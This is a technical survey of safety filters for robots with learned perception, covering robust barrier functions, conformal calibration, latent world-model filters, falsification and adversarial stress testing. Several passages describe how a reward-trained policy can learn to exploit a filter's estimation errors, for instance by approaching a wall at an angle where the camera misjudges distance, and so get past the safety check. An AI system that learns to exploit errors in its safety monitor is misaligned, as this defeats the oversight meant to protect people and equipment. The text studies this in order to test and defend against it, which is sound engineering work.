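Dean and colleagues compared an ordinary barrier filter with a robust one, which assumed an estimation error of at most 0.2. Each filter had to keep a simulated Segway within limits on its pitch angle and pitch rate. A regression model estimated the Segway's position and pitch from images taken by a fixed virtual camera. It was trained on 800 images with noisy labels, taken at evenly spaced positions and angles. From the same starting state, the Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter and stayed inside with the robust one. The result was the same when they replaced the learned estimator with a constant error of 0.2 in the pitch angle.

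Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, applied the method to a real Segway and combined it with a backup controller. The Segway drove forward at 1 m/s and had to stay behind a line 2 m from the origin. It estimated its position with a commercial camera that tracks its own motion. With the ordinary filter, the true position crossed the line after 6.7 seconds, but the estimated position stayed behind it, so the Segway's own log would have shown no violation. With the robust filter and an assumed error of at most 0.4 m, both positions stayed behind the line. In simulation, a constant error of 0.4 m took the Segway over the line after 3 seconds with the ordinary filter.

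The term ‖u‖ turns the usual quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is harder to solve, but the Segway's computer solved it 250 times a second. The guarantee was weaker than the theorem's because the team took the 0.4 m bound from trial data and estimated some Lipschitz constants by sampling. The team tested only one manoeuvre.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) proposes a robust barrier function that can be designed without knowing the size of the state-estimation error in advance, and tests it in simulation. No such method can keep a machine behind a fixed line whatever the error, because if a car's distance sensor could be wrong by any amount, its readings can't determine when the car must brake.

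### A bound measured on one policy

An engineer usually measures ε by running some controller and comparing the estimates with the truth, so the measurement covers only the states that this controller visits. Suppose the engineer tests the car's camera on head-on approaches, finds that it overestimates distance by at most 0.3 m, and adds 0.3 m to the braking distance. At an angle, the same camera overestimates by 1 m. The table shows what happens when the car accelerates fully from rest at 10 m towards a line 1 m from the wall. It ignores the slightly longer path at an angle.

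| Approach | Overestimate | Time to the line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, accurate estimate | 0 m | 5.0 s | stops 0.3 m short of the wall |
| Head-on, largest measured error | 0.3 m | 4.9 s | stops at the wall |
| At an angle | 1.0 m | 4.7 s | hits the wall at 1.2 m/s |

A policy trained for speed would learn to approach at an angle if the penalty for crashing were small. It doesn't need a model of the camera's errors to do this, because the angled approach gets more reward. If the policy also takes camera images as input, it can learn which scenes precede late braking. Training favours overestimates of distance, as it favours the dangerous errors of a learned certificate, because underestimates only slow the car down.

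There is little measured evidence for this effect. In the Segway simulation with the learned estimator, the largest error was 0.183 with the ordinary filter and 0.201 with the robust one, slightly more than the assumed 0.2. The estimator and starting state were the same, so the difference came from the states the Segway reached under each filter. But the difference is tiny, each filter was run only once, and neither run involved a policy trained for reward. None of the experiments described in this section trained a policy behind a perception-based filter and tracked the estimator's error during training.

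### Conformal bounds and the policy's influence on the data

Conformal prediction replaces the engineer's guess at ε with a calibrated bound. To calibrate the car's camera, the engineer makes 99 runs, records only the largest overestimate in each because errors within a run depend on each other, and uses the 95th smallest of these as the bound. A new run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that its largest overestimate exceeds the bound is at most 5%. The method works for any estimator, including a neural network, and does not require knowing how its errors arise.

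The argument assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change of policy breaks this assumption. Suppose that 97 of the 99 runs were head-on, with errors of up to 0.3 m, and two were at an angle, with errors of 1 m. The bound is at most 0.3 m, and the 5% guarantee holds for further runs with the same mix of approaches. Once a policy learns to approach at an angle every time, the error exceeds the bound on every run.

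The bound can break the assumption even if the policy stays the same, because a larger bound makes the filter intervene earlier and the car then visits different states from those in the calibration runs. An engineer can calibrate again with the finished policy and filter, but if this changes the bound, it also changes the closed loop. The final combination therefore needs new test runs, and any further training of the policy makes those runs out of date.

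### Filters that work from images

For some tasks, nobody can write down the state that a filter would need. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use the example of a robot arm that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Their latent safety filter learns its own state from camera images, in three steps:

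1. Train a world model on recorded images and actions. An encoder compresses each image into a vector, the latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state for a given action.
2. Label the recorded images as failures or not, and train a classifier on the latent states. Its output replaces the distance to the failure set.
3. Learn a reachability value and a fallback policy by reinforcement learning, entirely on the world model's predictions.

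During operation, it works like any other reachability filter with a fallback policy, but on the predicted latent state.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car with constant speed and one round obstacle, for which they could compute the true safe set. The image-based filter wrongly accepted 0.3% of all states, compared with 1.1% for a filter trained on the true state, but it wrongly rejected 2.1%, compared with 0.8%. Its fallback policy avoided a crash from 240 of 250 states where a crash was avoidable, and the other filter's fallback policy did so from 246.

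They then trained the world model on data without right turns. The resulting filter rejected states from which only a right turn could save the car, which is a cautious error. Missing data can also cause dangerous errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a world model whose training data never included a car entering a certain failure region. When the imagined car drove in, the model's next prediction placed it at a safe spot elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is safe.

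In Nakamura and colleagues' simulated manipulation task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The task policy failed in 36% of 50 runs without a filter and in 20% with the latent filter. A version of SQRL, the earlier method with a learned risk threshold, failed in 28% of runs at one threshold and in 22% at a stricter one, where it also left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

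For the real bag of sweets, the team trained a policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter didn't hinder a good policy. It also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of bag made of stiffer material. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the stiffer bags as bags, but the prediction network had learned only how the training bags move.

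The classifier labels each state as a failure or not, without indicating how close it is to failure. According to *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), this keeps the value function from learning smooth slopes, so the filter cannot rank actions by safety until the last moment. Latent filters that switch to a fallback can tolerate this better than filters that make small corrections, because small corrections depend on the slope.

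### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues make the filter avoid states where the world model is unreliable. Like Dyna-SAuR, their method treats ensemble disagreement as a failure, in this case when predictions of the next latent state differ by more than a threshold. The reachability computation then finds actions that avoid both known failures and unfamiliar situations.

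Conformal prediction sets the threshold using recorded runs that the networks did not train on. This limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar. It does not limit how often the filter misses a dangerous transition, because the calibration data contain no labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions.

How well the filter detects unsafe states depends heavily on its threshold. In a driving task where the training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. A method that judged only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar, ignoring the action that led there, recognised 56%. It missed unsafe states because the world model's false predictions look like ordinary states.

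The main simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The table gives results, in percent, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent filter, known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71 | 28 | 1 | 14 |
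| Known failures and disagreement | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

Total uncertainty also includes the randomness of the motion, which more data would not remove. A filter that avoids total uncertainty fails slightly less often but leaves far more runs unfinished. The best version still failed in a fifth of runs. Seo and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, and that the world model can also be wrong in familiar situations.

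An ensemble gives no warning when all its networks share an error, as happened in a test from *When World Models Lie*. A simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement stayed low there, and the car crashed with Seo and colleagues' method. It also crashed with a method that adjusts its threshold by comparing the learned value with its training target. The value and the target matched because both came from the same wrong world model.

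The paper's own filter measures the error at each step by comparing the latent state that the world model predicted with the one that the encoder infers from the new image. It computes a radius from recent errors and judges the proposed action by the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted state. The radius grew in the slippery zone, and the filter steered away from the obstacle in time. The paper also reports significantly fewer failures than with earlier latent filters, both in simulation and on a real robot.

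The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which doesn't need exchangeable data. After each miss, meaning an error larger than the radius, the method widens the radius, and after each step without a miss it lets the radius shrink. If the target miss rate is m and the step size is λ, the actual miss rate over T steps differs from the target by at most

(max(m, 1 − m) + λ)/(λT).

With m = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, this is 19/T, so up to 29% of the errors could exceed the radius over 100 steps, and up to 12% over 1,000 steps. The bound holds whatever the policy does, which is useful when the policy changes its own data. But it limits only the average miss rate, so the misses could all fall in the last second before a crash.

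Very large radii include latent states that correspond to nothing physical, so the filter caps the radius, using ordinary conformal prediction on earlier runs to set the cap. The capped filter's guarantee again assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and a policy can break that assumption by moving to places where the world model's errors are larger.

### Hazards that the sensors do not show

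Comparing predictions with images can't reveal a danger that the images don't show. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies two such cases on a real robot arm. In one, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. A colour camera shows some melting but not the temperature.

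The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials with a filter trained on colour and infrared images, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials with a filter trained on colour images alone. The colour-only filter intervened earlier on average, but its fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. Its world model had not learned that lifting the pan lowers the risk, and in one recorded example it wrongly predicted that lifting would lead to overheating.

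The team estimated that colour images remove about 22% of the uncertainty about safety and infrared images remove 80%. The gap in classification accuracy was much smaller, at 87% against 97%, because most of the images were safe and a classifier could do well by calling nearly everything safe.

An infrared camera helped even when the robot had it only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a world model that received colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. With this model, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although the colour images contained no more information about temperature than before. The filter had learned which action helps but not when to take it, so it intervened earlier than the filter with an infrared camera and at less consistent temperatures.

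In the other case, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. A camera can show a spill, but not whether one is about to happen. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model trained on colour images assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it did so for only one such movement.

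Kim and colleagues corrected this optimism with conformal prediction. They used the 50 spills to set a threshold on the predicted failure probability, aiming to let through 12% of spills. This gave thresholds of 2% for the colour-only filter and 24% for the filter with touch. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, both filters let the robot spill in 14%, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the colour-only filter allowed it in 18% of trials and the filter with touch in 60%. Calibration made the colour-only filter about as safe as the one with touch, but only by making it block most harmless pours.

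The calibration spills all came from one policy that the team had trained to spill, so the 12% target applies to that policy's movements. Another policy, rewarded for pouring and trained behind the filter, would keep whichever movements got past the threshold, and these could be spills that don't show up on camera.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the general form of the problem with the empty and full bottles. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike, so it either blocks the safe one or accepts the unsafe one. The paper groups similar latent states and actions in recorded data to measure how conservative this makes a filter. It compares three designs that differ in where the safety labels enter training. One uses the labels to train the world model, so that the latent state keeps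 safety-relevant information. This can preserve a difference that the sensors pick up, but if two bottles look alike in every image, only another sensor, such as touch, can distinguish them.

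## Searching for failures of the whole system

A filter can pass every test alone and still fail when it runs with a particular policy, camera and set of brakes. Suppose the car's filter brakes fully when the estimated distance to the wall falls to v²/2 + 0.3 m. The camera overestimates distance by 0.3 m when the car approaches at an angle, and the brakes respond 0.15 s late, so at 2 m/s the car travels another 0.3 m before it starts to slow. The extra 0.3 m in the filter's threshold is enough to cover either error, but not both. A car that approaches at an angle at 2 m/s starts to brake 1.7 m from the wall and hits it at about 0.8 m/s.

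The policy determines whether the two errors coincide. A policy that always drives head-on at 2 m/s never crashes this way, but one that has learned to approach at an angle does on every run. Engineers therefore have to test the policy, filter, estimator and machine together and look for runs in which small errors add up.

### Failure as a search problem

Engineers call this search falsification. A run starts in state x₀, and at each step t the environment contributes a disturbance dₜ. This stands for everything the machine doesn't control, such as gusts, sensor noise or another vehicle's next move. With l(x) as the safety margin, which is negative in the failure set, the search tries to

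minimise, over x₀, d₀, d₁, …, the lowest value of l(xₜ) during the run.

The policy π, the filter φ and the estimator stay fixed. Together they determine the action, and the action and the disturbance determine the next state:

uₜ = φ(x̂ₜ, π(x̂ₜ)), xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, dₜ),

where x̂ₜ is the estimated state. Each candidate costs one simulated run. The search also needs limits on the disturbances, since a hard enough push knocks over any robot.

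A run with a negative margin proves that the system can fail, at least in the simulator, and shows exactly how. A search that finds no such run may have missed one. Falsification differs from the search for counterexamples to a certificate, which looks for single states where a condition fails, whether or not the machine ever reaches them.

### Choosing the next run

Random sampling draws each run from the conditions that the engineer expects in use. It needs no assumptions about the system, and the share of failed runs estimates the failure rate. But it takes many runs to find rare failures. Suppose the camera's error is constant during a run and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the car crashes if the camera overestimates the distance by more than 40 cm. A crash then happens about once in 32,000 runs. Random disturbances also tend to cancel out. If a gust pushes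 a drone left or right at random at each of 100 steps, the net push typically equals about ten gusts, compared with 100 if the gusts all push the same way.

The cross-entropy method moves the sampling towards bad runs. In the camera example, the engineer draws 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 with the lowest margins, and shifts the centre of the distribution to their average error, about 18 cm. After another 1,000 runs the centre is at about 35 cm, where 31% of runs crash. To estimate the true failure rate, the engineer weights each crash by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the shifted one. The method works well if the worst runs resemble each other. If the system can fail in two unrelated ways, the sampling may concentrate on one and miss the other.

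Bayesian optimisation suits tests in which only a few runs are practical, for example because a real robot has to perform them. It fits a statistical model to the margins measured so far, then uses it to choose a next run whose margin is likely to be low or is still very uncertain. It can search over a handful of quantities, such as starting speed, distance and angle, but not over a separate disturbance at each of 200 time steps. It also relies on similar runs having similar margins, which may not be true of a filter that switches between two controllers.

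Gradient-based search can handle long disturbance sequences. If the simulator is differentiable, one backward pass through a run computes how the lowest margin would change with each disturbance, and the search adjusts them all together. It finds only a local minimum, so the engineer has to restart it from many points. Collisions and switching filters make the margin jump, which gives misleading gradients. A projection filter also removes part of the gradient, as it does in training.

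### Stress testing by reinforcement learning

Adaptive stress testing trains an agent to find a system's most likely failure by choosing disturbances step by step. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the agent picks a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the system under test responds. The simulator then returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred, and the agent's reward depends on both. The agent doesn't need access to the simulator's internals, so the method also works for systems that can't be differentiated.

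If the reward adds up the logarithms of the likelihoods, the best-scoring failure is the most probable one. Suppose a slippery floor shifts the car by a random distance at each step, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Sixteen shifts of 2.5 cm move the car 40 cm, and so does a single shift of 40 cm. Compared with a run without any shifts, the sixteen small shifts lower the log-likelihood by 2, while the single large shift lowers it by 32. The search therefore favours failures in which many ordinary disturbances add up.

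The best-known application is to ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests of a prototype in an encounter simulator, which found several categories of near mid-air collision that the testers reported to the developers. A differential version of the method looked for encounters in which ACAS X did worse than TCAS, an existing collision-avoidance system, and the results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. When a simulator's internal state is inaccessible, the search chooses the random seed for each step, so it can replay a run by reusing the seeds.

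*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to simulated cars, where deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search did, and did so more efficiently. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), the agent disturbs the images that a neural controller receives. For a filter that relies on a camera, such tests can reveal combinations of perception errors and motion that separate tests of the camera and the filter would miss.

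Stress testing tends to find failures that no controller could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. To counter both problems, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) add knowledge about driving to the search in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They report that the search then covers a larger and more varied part of the possible failures. An engineer testing a filter can also rerun each failure with the best available avoidance controller acting from the start. If that controller fails too, the run gives little information about the filter.

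### Filters trained against an adversary

Adversaries can also help build the filter. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, train a fallback policy and an adversary against each other in simulation. The fallback policy tries to keep the lowest margin of the run high, while the adversary chooses disturbances that lower it. The adversary responds after the fallback policy has acted, so the value of a state is

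V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) }.

This is the reachability value with a worst-case disturbance added. For example, if a disturbance can reduce the car's braking by up to 0.2 m/s², V is d − v²/1.6, and the car needs 2.5 m to stop from 2 m/s instead of 2 m. Training samples from a pool of earlier adversaries, favouring the more successful ones, to keep the fallback policy from specialising against a single opponent.

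The test system was a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the true worst-case disturbance on a grid of 91 million cells. Hsu and colleagues attacked the car with this disturbance from 395 starting states. Without a filter, the task policy failed from all of these states, but the learned fallback policy could keep the car safe from each of them. The table gives results averaged over three random seeds.

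| How the filter judges a proposed action | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| Sign of the learned critic | 94% |
| Learned critic with a threshold of 0.05 | 100% |
| One simulated run against the learned adversary | 99% |
| All disturbances within the bound, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

The choice of starting states makes all four filters look better than they are, because the test excluded states from which the fallback policy failed to save the car. These made up 10.4% of the states from which an optimal controller could have saved it.

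A weak fallback policy makes the filter more cautious because it fails its simulated runs, but a weak adversary makes the filter unsafe because a simulated run can succeed even though a worse disturbance exists. If the car's adversary has learned to reduce braking by only 0.1 m/s², the filter accepts 2.2 m as enough distance at 2 m/s, and the car can hit the wall at about 0.7 m/s. In the race-car simulation, the learned adversary failed to defeat the fallback policy from 12% of the states where the computed disturbance defeated it.

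The last filter in the table avoids this problem by not using the adversary. It computes a region that contains every position the car could reach under any allowed disturbance, and accepts the action only if this region stays clear of obstacles. The guarantee lasts for the length of the prediction, or indefinitely if the region ends inside a set where the car can stay safe. However, this filter intervenes more often. The calculation also uses linearised dynamics, so the team widened the disturbance bound by 5% to cover the error.

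For a walking robot, such regions quickly become too large to be useful. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates a single match, in which the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy while a learned adversary attacks. The filter accepts the action if the robot reaches a stable stance without falling. The simulation uses the robot's full model, with 36 state variables and 12 controls. On two real four-legged robots, the filter coped with tugging and with terrain that the model did not include. The paper argues that one match is enough because a strategy that beats the worst-case opponent beats all others. This is true of the actual worst case, but the race-car results show that a learned adversary can be weaker than that.

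### How strong is the adversary?

Two policies trained against each other can oscillate without settling. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by making the adversary learn faster than the controller and adjusting the critic for how both will respond to it. The paper proves that training converges to a local equilibrium if it starts close enough to one.

The MAGICS tournaments show that a failure rate measured only against the training adversary can be much too low. On a pendulum, a controller loses if it can't swing the pendulum up in time or if the adversary topples it. A baseline controller trained with an adversarial version of SAC lost 20% of its games against the adversary it had trained with, 39% against the adversary from MAGICS, and 40% against one from a simplified version of MAGICS. The A2C-based MAGICS controller lost 21% of its games against its own adversary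 and 33% against the simplified version's.

The hardware test used a Unitree Go2 robot with a policy trained in simulation against pulls of up to 50 newtons. A person pulled the robot by hand from different directions for 25 seconds, with a peak force above 120 newtons, and it stayed up. With a policy trained by ISAACS, the robot fell at a lower peak force. Because the pulls were applied by hand, they were not identical for the two policies, and the test did not measure a failure rate.

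The earlier adversarially trained filters switch to the fallback policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use the same kind of critic to make smaller corrections. Their filter picks the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x)),

where β sets how much of the current safety value must remain after the step. Searching for the worst d for every candidate u would take too long, so a learned adversary supplies it.

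An adversary trained only against the fallback policy may respond badly to other actions, so the filter could choose an action that looks safe only because the adversary fails to find an effective attack. Oh and colleagues therefore train the adversary further against controllers saved from several training runs. They prove that an action that passes the test is also safe, according to the critic, against adversaries whose network weights are close to the trained ones, but a very different attack could still succeed.

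In simulation, a Go2 robot walked towards a target while the adversary applied up to 50 newtons anywhere on its torso, in any direction. The robot avoided falling in 16% of 50 trials without a filter, in 38% with a switching filter and in 100% with the new filter. With no falls in 50 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test was also easier than it looks, because the filter evaluated each action against the same adversary that then attacked the robot. A separately trained opponent would have been a better test, as the MAGICS tournaments suggest.

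The team ran a stronger test on a pendulum with two state variables. They froze the complete closed loop and computed the worst disturbance on a grid. All 20 runs that started near the edge of the certified set stayed safe, as did the runs with two barriers that were more cautious. Nobody can compute this attack for larger systems, but a tester can approximate it by training a new adversary against the finished system.

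### What a learned adversary leaves out

Even a perfect adversary searches only the disturbances that its designer allowed. One that can only push the robot will not discover what happens when the floor is slippery, the camera readings are wrong or a command arrives late, unless these are part of dₜ. The search is also limited by the simulator's errors. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, even the worst simulated run will look safer than the same run on the real robot.

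For filters that work inside a learned world model, the search for failures can also be limited to states close to the training data. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains a latent safety filter against an adversary that perturbs the predicted next state. Training ends an imagined run when the predicted state looks too unlike the data. This keeps the filter from learning from nonsense predictions, but it also keeps the adversary from exploring what happens beyond the data, where a task policy might go.

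The adversary also has a different goal from the task policy. It looks for the most harmful disturbance, which may never occur in practice. The task policies in these tests were simple controllers. The Go2 used a path follower, and the race car used a trajectory optimiser with a penalty for violations. Neither controller had trained behind the filter, so neither could have learned to exploit its errors.

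### Training a policy as a test of the filter

A policy that trains for reward behind a frozen filter is itself a search for errors that pay. It controls the proposals, where an adversary controls the disturbances, so the two searches can find different failures. A designer can turn this into a test. None of the studies described here has run the whole procedure below, so it is a proposal:

1. Freeze the filter, including its thresholds and the state estimator.
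2. Train several task policies behind it, from different initial weights and with varied starting states. Use more than one reward, and include rewards that favour states near the limits. Train one more policy whose only reward is for reaching the failure set.
3. Save each policy at regular intervals and run every saved version from the same starting states. Log the true state, the estimate, the proposed action, the executed action and the filter's score at each step.
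4. For every run that fails, restart the simulator from the logged states and apply the best available avoiding controller. The last state from which it succeeds marks the fatal action.
5. Repair the part that caused the failure, and refit the filter on the logged failures together with the old data.
6. Repeat with new policies, trained from new initial weights.

All of this should be done in a simulator, or on a small, slow robot whose crashes do no harm. Two existing experiments cover part of it. Wu and colleagues keep a pretrained filter in place while their policies train, and *FAITH* includes a test with a frozen filter and a new policy. Neither experiment includes refitting the filter and then testing it against another new set of policies.

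The logs in step 3 can be used to find the faulty part. If the filter accepts the fatal action even when it receives the true state, the certificate is wrong. If it accepts the action only with the estimated state, the estimator is at fault. If the filter rejected the proposal and the machine failed anyway, the error lies in the correction, the fallback policy or the machine's response to the command. These diagnoses depend on the quality of the avoiding controller in step 4. A poor controller places the fatal action too early in the run, and refitting the filter on such labels makes it too cautious.

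The car with the wrong braking limit shows why the starting states should vary. If it accelerates from rest 10 m from the wall, it can still stop until it is 5 m away and moving at 3.2 m/s. The filter accepts full acceleration for another half second, until the car is 3.3 m away. With ten decisions per second, each crash from this start yields about five accepted actions that lead to failure, all at speeds between 3.2 and 3.7 m/s. A flexible network refitted on these actions may correct the limit at those speeds and leave it wrong at 2 m/s. A car that starts 4 m from the wall passes its last safe state at 2 m/s, so including such starts exposes the remaining error.

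Training a policy to cause failures can expose filter errors that the current rewards give no reason to exploit. This is a fair test because a filter is supposed to work with any policy. Action aliasing makes the search harder, since the policy gets little guidance towards a gap in states where the filter intervenes. The search therefore needs plenty of exploration and starting states close to the edge of the certified set.

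Comparing the trained policies with a random policy and an untrained network behind the same filter, as described earlier, shows whether reward leads the trained policies into false-safe states. The repairs generalise if new policies find fewer failures after each refit. If they find just as many in other places, the filter probably needs a wider margin or a different design.

### What a test without failures proves

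After the searches and repairs, the designer can estimate how often the finished system fails by running it under randomly drawn conditions. The 3/n rule used earlier comes from the probability (1 − p)ⁿ that n independent runs all succeed when the failure rate is p. Setting this to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. With one failure in 3,000 runs, it rises to about 0.16%. Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how long a run lasts. If each run takes ten seconds, 3,000 runs are just over eight hours of driving, and a failure rate of 0.1% would mean one crash every 2.8 hours on average.

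The runs must be independent. The thousands of time steps within a run don't count as separate samples because they depend on each other. Running one trained policy 3,000 times also doesn't show that the training method is reliable, because for that claim each trained policy counts as one sample. If five policies trained from five random seeds all turn out safe, the failure rate among future policies could still be as high as 45%.

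Like the statistical guarantees described earlier, the bound applies only to the distribution that the runs came from. Suppose the car fails in 10% of its angled approaches and never fails head-on. If 1% of the test runs are at an angle, the overall failure rate is 0.1%, and a test of 3,000 runs has a 5% chance of finding no failures. In a car park where half the approaches are at an angle, the same car would fail in 5% of runs. A stress test that finds no failures gives no such bound, because its runs depend on each other and don't follow the distribution expected in use.

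Passing the 3,000-run test is weaker evidence after repeated attempts. A system that fails on average once in a thousand runs passes about 5% of the time, so if an engineer tests ten independently built versions that are all this bad, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If a failure leads to a repair, the clean runs from before the repair no longer count, and the repaired system needs 3,000 new ones.

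A measured failure rate no longer applies once the policy is retrained, even if the filter stays the same, because the new policy visits different states. Changing the reward, a threshold, the camera or the brakes also invalidates it. The designer can replay the starting states and disturbances from logged failures on the new version to check quickly whether an old fault has come back, but estimating the new failure rate requires new runs.
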